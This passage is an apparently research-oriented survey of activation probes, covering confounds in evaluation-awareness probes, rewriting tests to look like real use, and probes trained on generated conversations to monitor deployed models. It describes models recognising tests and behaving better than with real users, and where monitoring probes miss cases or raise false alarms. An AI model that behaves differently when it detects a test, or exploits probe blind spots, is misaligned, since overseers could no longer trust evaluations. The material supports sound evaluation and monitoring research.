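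Zhang and Zhong don't report accuracy separately for original, rewritten and generated texts, but the corpus is large enough to do so. Fear is the rarest class among the original comments, with 6,794. Holding out a tenth of these, and the same number from each other class, would give about 680 comments per class and nearly 4,800 in total, enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point. If probes trained on the mixed corpus stayed near 0.8 on those comments, authorship would matter little. Comparing them with a probe trained only on original comments would show whether the generated text had helped.

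The rewritten Wikipedia passages have a more extreme version of this problem, but only in the neutral class. People wrote the neutral passages and models wrote all the emotional ones, so a probe could separate the two perfectly in this dataset by detecting whether a person or a model wrote the text. This cue doesn't distinguish the 11 tones from one another, because the same five models wrote all of them. Having those models also paraphrase each passage in a neutral tone would remove the cue.

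## Evaluation-awareness probes: a confound in natural data, exposed by rewriting

Generated text introduced a confound in the rewritten Wikipedia passages, but in research on evaluation awareness it exposed one that was already in the human-written data.

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters because a model that recognises a safety test could behave better on it than with real users, making the results a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

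### Labels from benchmarks and chat logs

Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested suggests a test, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, probed the activations of Llama 3.3 70B instead. A probe needs labelled prompts. Benchmarks and chat logs supply them without anyone having to judge individual prompts, because a benchmark question is by definition a test and a logged user message is not.

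The two kinds of prompt also look different. One of Nguyen and colleagues' training sets contrasts exam questions about what people believe with requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the published example, the exam question is a long puzzle about three office workers and a plant, and the user's request is "Make for me a google chrome extension". A probe could separate such prompts by length, topic or layout.

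Nguyen and colleagues checked for simple shortcuts. Their preferred probe, built from direct questions about being tested, reached an AUROC of 0.816 on a standard set of test and deployment prompts. Prompt length alone gave 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so they concluded that the probe had learned something meaningful. But Noël later trained a classifier on the same set using only which words each prompt contains, and it reached 0.993. This shows that a high score on this set requires no notion of being tested. It doesn't prove that the probe relied on vocabulary, because the classifier, unlike the probe, was trained on the set's own labels. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that their probe tended to mistake real users' maths requests for tests.

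### Crossing context with format

Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (March 2026) tested the shortcut directly with a factorial design. The design crosses context (whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use) with format (whether it has the rigid layout of a benchmark or the free form of a chat message).

Natural data easily fill two of the four cells. The benchmark questions come from MMLU (multiple-choice exams), ARC (school science) and GSM8K, and the chat messages are conversation openers from ShareGPT. For tests in chat format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.

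Ordinary requests in benchmark format are very rare in natural data, so DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, wrote them. It first classified each ShareGPT message as suited to the MMLU, ARC or GSM8K format, or to none of them. Devbunova left out the messages that suited none, and DeepSeek rewrote the rest in the matching format. For an MMLU-style question, it had to supply exactly four options, keep the original intent, and avoid marking the right answer or mentioning a test.

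Devbunova also controlled for length and leaked answers. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chat messages, so Devbunova divided the questions into 30 length bins and matched each bin with an equal number of chat messages of similar length. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind. DeepSeek had sometimes added an answer, for example after the word "Answer:", and Devbunova removed these.

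The probes used the last token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe was trained only on the two natural cells, benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages, and a second probe was trained on all four cells. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt "evaluation" at layer 24.

| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
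| Test, chat format | MuTual opening lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, chat format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe looks almost perfect on the natural cells, but it misclassifies 94.5% of the rewritten chat prompts, a figure that hardly changes between layers. More benchmark questions and chat messages from the same sources could not have revealed this, because format and context always match in those sources.

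A formal tone alone had almost no effect. When DeepSeek rewrote the chat messages in formal, impersonal language but kept them free-form, the probe labelled about 0% of them "evaluation". With both a formal tone and a benchmark layout, the figure was 88 to 91%. DeepSeek also wrote the formal free-form messages, so its authorship can't be the cause.

The leaked answers had a surprisingly large effect. Before Devbunova removed them, the probe labelled only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation", probably because it uses only the last token, and a prompt that finishes with an answer ends differently from the benchmark questions in its training data. If the answers had been left in, the experiment would have considerably understated how much the probe depends on format.

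### Format as a genuine cue

The probe may still detect something relevant to evaluation awareness. A model may well classify a question with four lettered options as a test, whoever wrote the original. If so, the probe correctly detects that classification, even though it is wrong about where the prompt came from.

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons were about format or artificial-looking details. In models of around 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, and more of the reasons were about the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered. These results suggest that small models recognise tests largely by format, though a model's stated reasons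 may not match its computation.

A larger model can distinguish a test-like format from an actual test when the prompt gives it a reason to. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being tested. On MMLU questions, it did so 99.7% of the time. The rate fell to 0.1% when the system prompt said the interaction was not an evaluation, even though the question format was unchanged.

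The rewrites therefore show only that the standard probe's accuracy on natural data is no evidence that a model represents being tested as anything more than a certain layout. A probe used to monitor real traffic would also raise false alarms when students paste in homework with that layout.

### What the repaired probe may have learned

The four-cell probe made far fewer mistakes on the rewritten prompts, and Devbunova concludes that it learned the underlying concept. But the probe was trained on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested on the other 20%, which come from the same sources. Crossing context with format does not control for source. Every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT, directly or through DeepSeek, and no evaluation prompt does, so a probe that recognised ShareGPT material would get every label right.

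The perfect score on the MuTual lines shows that this problem occurs in practice. Devbunova kept only the first line of each dialogue, which leaves out the part that makes it a test. A line such as "Have you met the new manager yet?" (an invented example) contains no sign of an evaluation, so a probe that labels 100% of these lines correctly must be using something else. The lines seem to address another person, whereas ShareGPT messages address a chatbot. The MuTual lines are also shorter, because the length matching covered only the two cells used for the standard probe.

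Authorship is a confound in the benchmark-format cells, since DeepSeek wrote all the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts. The random split could also help the probe. If a ShareGPT message is in the training set and its rewrite is in the test set, the probe was trained on the same content with the right label, and the paper mentions no rule against this.

Devbunova tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks of harmful requests that neither probe had seen. Both probes labelled every prompt "deployment", although all of them are tests. This is evidence against the simplest version of the source explanation, that the probes label anything unlike ShareGPT as a test. The result is consistent with the probes detecting direct requests to an assistant, which are common in ShareGPT and the safety benchmarks but not in MuTual or MMLU.

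The most informative extra cell would contain evaluation prompts from ShareGPT. Researchers could present the same ShareGPT request twice, once after a statement that it belongs to a test and once after a statement that a user sent it. A probe that had learned to detect the source would give both versions the same label. An easier check would add deployment prompts from another chat log, such as WildChat, in both formats. WildChat also consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so failing this check would be more informative than passing it.

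Benchmark questions rewritten as chat messages could replace the MuTual lines, so that DeepSeek's writing would appear under both labels. But the messages would still come from benchmarks, so source and context would remain linked. Their correct label would also be debatable. *Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness*, a preliminary forum write-up, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally no longer recognised questions from maths datasets as tests once they had been rewritten. If a model can't tell that a rewritten question is a test, a probe that labels it "evaluation" is detecting the question's origin rather than the model's awareness.

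### Rewriting tests to look like real use

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, had earlier used rewriting to make tests look more natural. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite 371 role-play prompts from a deception benchmark as casual messages, seven times each, and kept the version of each prompt that the probe from Nguyen and colleagues scored as most like deployment. The share of prompts above the deployment threshold then rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, compared with 15.1% after random changes to the text.

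Part of this rise comes from selection. Xiong and colleagues kept the version with the best probe score out of seven, or the original if none improved on it, so no prompt's score could fall. The random changes were not selected this way. To separate the effect of casual wording from that of selection, they could have scored one randomly chosen rewrite per prompt.

They also report that the rate of deceptive answers from six models fell by an average of 25 percentage points after the rewriting, and they attribute the drop to evaluation awareness. But the rewriting can change the task as well as the format. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who is spreading false rumours about a colleague. In the rewrite, a user asks for advice on how to spread them. A model might lie in character but refuse to help a real person lie, whether or not it suspects a test. The researchers checked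 by hand whether all 371 rewrites kept the original intent, but that check doesn't rule out this kind of change.

Even light rewording can affect how well models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that the mildest of several rewrites of the standard prompts significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of 36 models, while accuracy rose in some others. A rewrite is therefore most useful as a diagnostic when paired with a second rewrite that changes everything except the property of interest, as Devbunova's formal messages do.

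### One concept in 36 wordings

Another way to avoid the format problem is to keep the task text identical and state the context in words. Noël's framings do this, but different pairs gave quite different directions. Across all 36 pairs, 27% of the variance in the directions was common to every wording, 40% was specific to the description of the test, and 32% to the description of ordinary use. More examples with the same wording wouldn't have helped, because a single task already recovered a wording's direction with a cosine of 0.99.

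The choice of wording can reverse the apparent relationship between probe scores and model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that scores rise with size, while other published results suggest the opposite. Noël measured the correlation between score and size in four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One of his test framings describes a trial that an oversight team is watching. The correlation was +0.94 when he contrasted this framing with an agent halfway through a user's job, and −0.82 when he contrasted it with a private everyday chat. Of the 36 wordings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

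Correlations over four models are normally very unreliable, but the trend for a given wording was fairly stable. When Noël split the test prompts in half, the slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78 across the wordings. He also found both positive and negative slopes in two other model families. The finding of Chaudhary and colleagues held after he corrected for picking the best layer, the only correction he could apply to their data, but he could not test it with other wordings.

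Noël's remedy comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on arbitrary choices, such as which examiner marks an essay. It treats the wording as one draw from many possible wordings and estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the scores. With $k$ wordings and $n$ blocks of test prompts, the reliability of a comparison between models is

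$$\text{reliability} = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{W}{k} + \dfrac{P}{n} + \dfrac{R}{kn}}$$

Here $M$ is the variance due to real differences between models. $W$ is large when different wordings rank the models differently, $P$ is large when different test prompts do, and $R$ is the variance that remains. Suppose $M = 1$, $W = 9$, and the last two terms are negligible. One wording gives a reliability of 0.1, nine wordings give 0.5, and 36 give 0.8.

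In the Qwen2.5 data, differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one wording and one block of prompts, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take about nine wordings if models differ as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences he measured, even unlimited wordings would not be enough without more test prompts.

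He recommends reporting the score for every wording, combining every test framing with every deployment framing, and applying the same scoring to a direction that carries no information about testing. The exact figures may not carry over to other models. In the OLMo 2 family, for example, differences between models accounted for 13% of the variance. The wordings are also one researcher's choices, although the published correlations he compared them with fall within the range that these wordings produce.

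### Sixteen matched pairs on separate test sets

Also in August 2026, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau's *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested a direction on prompts quite unlike those that produced it. The direction came from 16 existing pairs of short prompts that differ only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The test set had 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat. In all six open models, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer.

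This is a harder test than Devbunova's 20% split because none of the test sources appears in the training pairs. Matching also makes it unlikely that the direction represents only benchmark layout. But the test prompts still differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, so a direction could separate them for reasons unrelated to testing. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at each layer, which is reassuring, but the main result uses the best layer. Noël's control is stricter because it also uses the best layer for the uninformative direction, and counts separation whichever class scores higher. On his test set, such directions reached 70 to 116% of the published scores he checked.

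The results for Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model and one of the six, are a more specific reason for doubt. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, the direction in its middle layers separated MASK from WildChat with an AUROC of about 0.3. That is below 0.5, so MASK tended to fall on the opposite side of the chat messages from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the benchmarks used to set the threshold. If the direction represented being tested, all the benchmarks should have fallen on the same side.

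Donnelly and colleagues tested a direction from the same 16 pairs against their model's § marker, which indicates whether the model took a prompt for a test. Across four datasets, the median AUROC was 0.485, slightly below chance. The only high score, 0.931, came from a benchmark where prompts start with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. The marker is an imperfect standard, since the researchers trained it into a single model and it responds more to exam-like questions than to suspicious requests.

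Steering with the same direction worked better. On HarmBench, steering toward evaluation raised the marker's rate from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering toward deployment lowered it to 0.2%. Heidari and colleagues likewise found that steering made models talk more often about being tested, although the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether they would do so without steering. A direction can evidently change a model's behaviour without detecting well what the model has recognised.

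## How well probes trained on generated conversations work on real ones

Monitoring a deployed language model with a probe takes little extra compute, because the probe uses activations the model already computes as it answers. But developers who want a probe to flag dangerous conversations seldom have enough real examples to train one, so they often train it on generated conversations and test it on conversations from other sources. These tests give the most direct evidence of how well the probes transfer. The usual score is again AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

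### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts in two steps. It first described pairs of situations, such as a chemical plant dumping waste near a fishing town and a school composting project losing volunteers. It then wrote a message for each situation in a specified tone, length, language and style. The researchers added the first step because direct requests had produced texts that depended too much on particular words. Even so, a classifier that saw only the words in each text classified 88.9% of the training texts correctly, using clues such as "crisis" and "minor".

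The best probe, on Llama 3.3 70B, scored above 0.99 on held-out generated texts and averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets. The outside datasets include medical transcriptions, doctor–patient dialogues and social media posts, and only one is synthetic. The probe transferred well, though not as well as its score on generated text suggested.

GPT-4o also labelled the outside datasets, so the probe may partly reproduce GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. When the researchers labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. They also removed conversations that GPT-4o rated as intermediate or labelled with low confidence, so the score of 0.916 reflects performance on fairly clear cases.

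A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many high-stakes conversations. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. It also tended to underestimate the stakes in the outside datasets, so a threshold chosen on generated text would miss more high-stakes cases there.

Some errors came from single words. The probe flagged a message about picking up a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same message without the word "emergency".

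A few real samples helped considerably. When McKenzie and colleagues continued training the probe on labelled samples from the outside datasets, 32 were enough to improve it. Training on generated data first worked better than using the real samples alone, even with 256 of them, although the advantage shrank as the number of real samples grew.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how much generated text to add when real examples are scarce. They started with one to ten real spam emails and had GPT-4o-mini write more. Doubling the set with generated emails helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but expanding it to 10 or 20 times its size reduced performance. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other.

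Performance fell most for probes that compare an activation with the average of each class. If generated emails expand a set of five real spam emails to 100, they make up 95% of the spam average, so their quirks largely determine it. A difference-of-means direction uses the same averages and probably has the same weakness, though Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test one.

### Three concepts and fourteen test sets

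In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) compared probes for three concepts. The high-stakes probes detect the same property as before, the harmful probes detect replies that could hurt someone, and the instruction probes detect whether a reply does what the user asked.

Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B generated the training data from two prompts. For each concept, each model wrote 600 conversations with each prompt. The general prompt gives a definition and one example. The detailed prompt also describes the kinds of conversation in the test sets, such as a doctor taking a patient's history, and each request is for one of those kinds.

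Checkervarty probed Gemma 3 27B. The probe scores every token and takes a weighted average in which high scores count more. Checkervarty trained it on 10 to 590 conversations, with eight random draws of each size, and tested it on 14 datasets containing 6,462 conversations.

The test sets are less natural than the word "real" suggests:

| Concept | Mostly natural test sets | Test sets with synthetic or constructed material |
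|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Chatbot conversations, medical transcriptions, doctor–patient dialogues | Conversations in which a model uses software tools |
| Harmful | Single exchanges with a chatbot | Everyday dilemmas, dilemmas faced by AI systems, harmful requests with template refusals |
| Instruction | None | All six, each pairing a reply that follows the instruction with one that doesn't |

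GPT-4 wrote the everyday dilemmas, which come from *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024). The AI dilemmas probably come from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of the instruction sets uses a corpus that LAION's *The OIG Dataset* describes as "almost purely a synthetic data set". Checkervarty also trained probes on "real" samples, but these come from the same sources as the test sets, so people didn't write all of them either.

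### Results by concept

The ranges in the table cover the four generators, and each value is an average over the concept's test sets.

| AUROC | General prompt, 590 samples | Detailed prompt, 80 samples | Detailed prompt, 590 samples | Real, 80 samples | Real, largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.84–0.90 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 (590 samples) |
| Harmful | 0.87–0.89 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 (170 samples) |
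| Instruction | 0.67–0.79 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.79 | 0.97 (300 samples) |

For high-stakes conversations, 80 generated samples were at least as useful as 80 real ones, and the gap was small even for the largest sets. Instruction probes depended much more on which model generated the data. Probes trained on 590 samples from DeepSeek scored 0.93, those trained on 590 from Nemotron scored 0.71, and those trained on 300 real samples scored 0.97.

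No generator was best in every case. Llama's conversations from the detailed prompt gave the best high-stakes probe at 590 samples but the worst harmfulness probe. More data didn't always help. With the general prompt, the score of the instruction probe trained on Llama's conversations fell from 0.78 at 80 samples to 0.71 at 590.

Natural test sets were not consistently harder than synthetic ones. With detailed prompts and 590 samples, the three mostly natural high-stakes sets averaged 0.96 to 0.98, while the synthetic tool-use conversations averaged only 0.82. But among the harmful sets, the natural chatbot exchanges scored lowest, at 0.74, and the others scored 0.93 to 0.97. Wrong labels may explain some of the low scores. When a language model reviewed contested samples, it rejected about a fifth of the labels in the tool-use set and a sixth in the chatbot set.

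These results apply to a developer who already knows a lot about the target conversations. Checkervarty used knowledge of how the test sets were built to write the detailed prompts. Even with the general prompt, Checkervarty used at least several hundred real samples per concept to decide when to stop training. A developer without real samples would have to decide some other way and might get a worse probe.

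### A gap that more samples do not close

Checkervarty also trained probes for each test set on only the matching kind of conversation. For example, the probe for doctor–patient dialogues used only generated or only real doctor–patient dialogues. To describe how performance grows with the number of samples $n$, Checkervarty fitted the curve

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

Here $L$ is the starting AUROC, $U$ is the level the curve approaches, and $k$ sets how steeply it rises. At $n = m$ the denominator is 2, so the probe has made half its total gain. Checkervarty calls $m$ the half-gain size.

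| Training samples of the matching kind | Half-gain size, generated | Half-gain size, real | Level, generated | Level, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Harmful | 7 | 9 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Instruction | 11 | 17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

These medians show that probes learn about as quickly from generated samples as from real ones, but level off at a lower value. Suppose an instruction probe starts at 0.5, with $k = 1$. With the generated values in the table, it reaches 0.67 after 11 samples, 0.81 after 110 and 0.84 after 1,100. The last 990 samples add less than 0.03, and more samples would not take it above 0.84. With the real values, the probe reaches 0.93 after 110 samples.

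The fits for single kinds of generated conversation use at most 80 samples, so the fitted levels are partly extrapolated. A separate experiment with up to 540 samples supports them in part. Checkervarty wrote a short prompt for each test set and trained a probe on the resulting conversations alone. The fitted level was only 0.78 to 0.85 for three of the six instruction sets but 0.97 or higher for the other three, so a good enough prompt can sometimes remove most of the gap.

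### Coverage

Instruction probes learn almost as quickly as the others from a single kind of conversation, but far more slowly from a mixture. With mixed generated data, the median half-gain size was 8 samples for high-stakes probes, 18 for harmful and 117 for instruction. Checkervarty attributes most of this difference to coverage, meaning how well samples of one kind of conversation train the probe for the other kinds.

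Suppose a concept has six equally common kinds, so a mixed set of 60 samples has ten of each. If the other 50 samples don't help the probe with a given kind, it needs six mixed samples to learn as much as it would from one matching sample. If they help as much as matching samples, it needs only one. The ratio $R$ is the half-gain size for the mixture divided by the half-gain size for the matching kind, so it should lie between 1 and the number of kinds, $K$.

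The median $R$ on generated data was 1.2 for high-stakes, 2.1 for harmful and 5.3 for instruction. The higher value for instruction makes sense because its kinds involve different failures. A probe that has learned to detect needless refusals is unlikely to detect a response that answers the previous question.

Removing the matching kind from the training set gave the same ranking. The remaining generated kinds still provided 95% of the improvement for high-stakes and 67% for instruction. With real samples, the figures were 95% and 51%.

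Measuring $R$ requires many learning curves, so Checkervarty proposes a shortcut. Train a probe on one kind, test it on the other kinds in the same dataset, and call the typical AUROC $T$. Then

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

The formula gives 1 when transfer is perfect ($T = 1$) and $K$ when transfer is at chance ($T = 0.5$). It is a straight line between these two points, and nothing in it is fitted to the data.

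High-stakes has four kinds and $T = 0.98$ on generated data:

$$R = 1 + 2 \times 3 \times 0.02 = 1.12$$

Instruction has six kinds and $T = 0.80$:

$$R = 1 + 2 \times 5 \times 0.20 = 3.0$$

The first estimate is close to the measured 1.2, but the second is well below 5.3. A developer would multiply the estimated ratios by the half-gain size for a single kind. The result for high-stakes is $7 \times 1.12 \approx 8$ samples, which matches the measured value. The result for instruction is $11 \times 3.0 = 33$ samples, less than a third of the measured 117.

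One likely reason is that $T$ is too optimistic when the same generator writes both the training and test conversations. When Checkervarty scored the same instruction probes on the actual test sets, $T$ fell from 0.80 to 0.66, which would raise the estimate to 4.4. But for the high-stakes probes, $T$ fell from 0.98 to 0.80, which would make a good estimate worse, at 2.2. With real samples for both training and testing, the rule came within a factor of two of the measured ratio on 12 of the 14 test sets, compared with 8 of 13 on generated data. The rule is useful for setting a rough budget and ranking concepts, but not for precise predictions.

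High-stakes probes may transfer so well partly because the same words about danger can appear in a medical report, a chat or a request to a software tool. The high-stakes test sets also don't pair each conversation with a low-stakes version on the same topic, so a probe can use topic as well. The instruction sets do pair replies to the same message, which prevents this. Pairing can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four harmful sets also use pairs, and harmful probes still transferred fairly well.

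The results for trained probes may not apply to difference-of-means directions. On generated high-stakes data, a direction from one kind separated the classes in other kinds with an AUROC of 0.95. For all three concepts, the directions for different kinds were nearly at right angles, so a low cosine similarity doesn't rule out good transfer. But on real high-stakes data, these directions scored only 0.62, compared with 0.87 for trained probes.

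### Which changes to generation helped

Describing the target conversations in the prompt helped most where the general prompt left the most room for improvement. At 590 samples, the detailed prompt raised the AUROC of instruction probes by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators. The gain was 0.03 to 0.11 for high-stakes probes and at most 0.03 for harmfulness probes.

Prompts based on real samples could help further. For each of six test sets, Claude Opus 5 read the samples and wrote five prompts, which DeepSeek used to generate training data. Data from the best prompt worked at least as well as every earlier dataset for that test set. The choice among the five changed the final AUROC by up to 0.23, but prompts that stayed close to the target hardly changed the half-gain size. Because Claude had read the test conversations themselves, some of the improvement may not carry over to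 new conversations from the same source.

Checkervarty also had language models write conversations to fool the probe, then added those that succeeded to the training data. When the models were given descriptions of the test sets, ten rounds of this raised scores by 0.12 for instruction probes, 0.05 for high-stakes probes and less than 0.01 for harmfulness probes. None of the resulting probes beat the best one trained on ordinary prompted data.

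Combining generators had mixed effects. Using four generators instead of one, each contributing 50 conversations from the general prompt, raised the average for the high-stakes concept from 0.84 to 0.94 but made little difference for harmful. For instruction, probes trained on the combined data did worse than those trained on Llama's data alone on four of the six test sets. Poor examples of a concept from one generator can evidently dilute good training data from another.

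Filtering the generated text made no measurable difference. Removing the conversations whose labels were easiest to predict from individual words changed AUROC by −0.0001 ± 0.0024, and rebalancing the conversations by their shape changed it by 0.002 ± 0.003. Checkervarty tested both filters only on the datasets designed to fool the probes, so they might help more with ordinary generated text. Still, these results suggest that deleting the most obvious examples can't replace generating better ones.

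### From conversations to single sentences

Coverage matters for sentences too, because a probe trained on openly angry sentences might not detect sarcastic ones. Researchers could test this with the labels in Kirsanov and colleagues' corpus by training an emotion probe on the literal sentences and measuring $T$ on the sarcastic, humorous, idiomatic and metaphorical ones. If $T$ were typically 0.75 across the five styles, the rule would give $R = 1 + 2 \times 4 \times 0.25 = 3$, so the probe would need about three times as many mixed sentences as sentences in the target style. Nobody has tested the rule on emotions, and results on human sentences could differ from those on Claude's.

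The high-stakes results are probably a better guide to openly expressed emotion than the instruction results. Open anger can show in a single sentence, but judging whether a reply follows an instruction requires comparing two messages. Sarcasm is closer to the instruction case because it often depends on what someone said earlier.

The sample sizes may not carry over to single sentences. A long conversation has many tokens that could reveal what the probe is meant to detect, but a sentence may have only a dozen tokens in total. The shortest texts that McKenzie and colleagues tested were prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, which averaged 23 tokens. The probe scored 0.90 on them, close to its overall average, but it also wrongly flagged very short social media posts such as "What's the schedule?"

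In the other direction, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, and that good transfer also required varied training data. Researchers who want to study sentences should therefore train probes on sentences.

Generated sentences may also be too easy to learn from, depending on the task. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) compared how easily models learn from human and generated datasets. For SST-5, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled with five levels of sentiment, most generated datasets were easier than the human one. The opposite was true for dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words.

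Finally, the conversation test sets leave out many difficult cases. McKenzie and colleagues removed texts with intermediate stakes, and Checkervarty kept harmful and instruction samples only when the judging models agreed on the label. A comparable emotion test would leave out every sentence that could express either anger or disappointment. Ordinary human writing includes many such sentences, so an emotion probe would probably score lower on it than the conversation results suggest.
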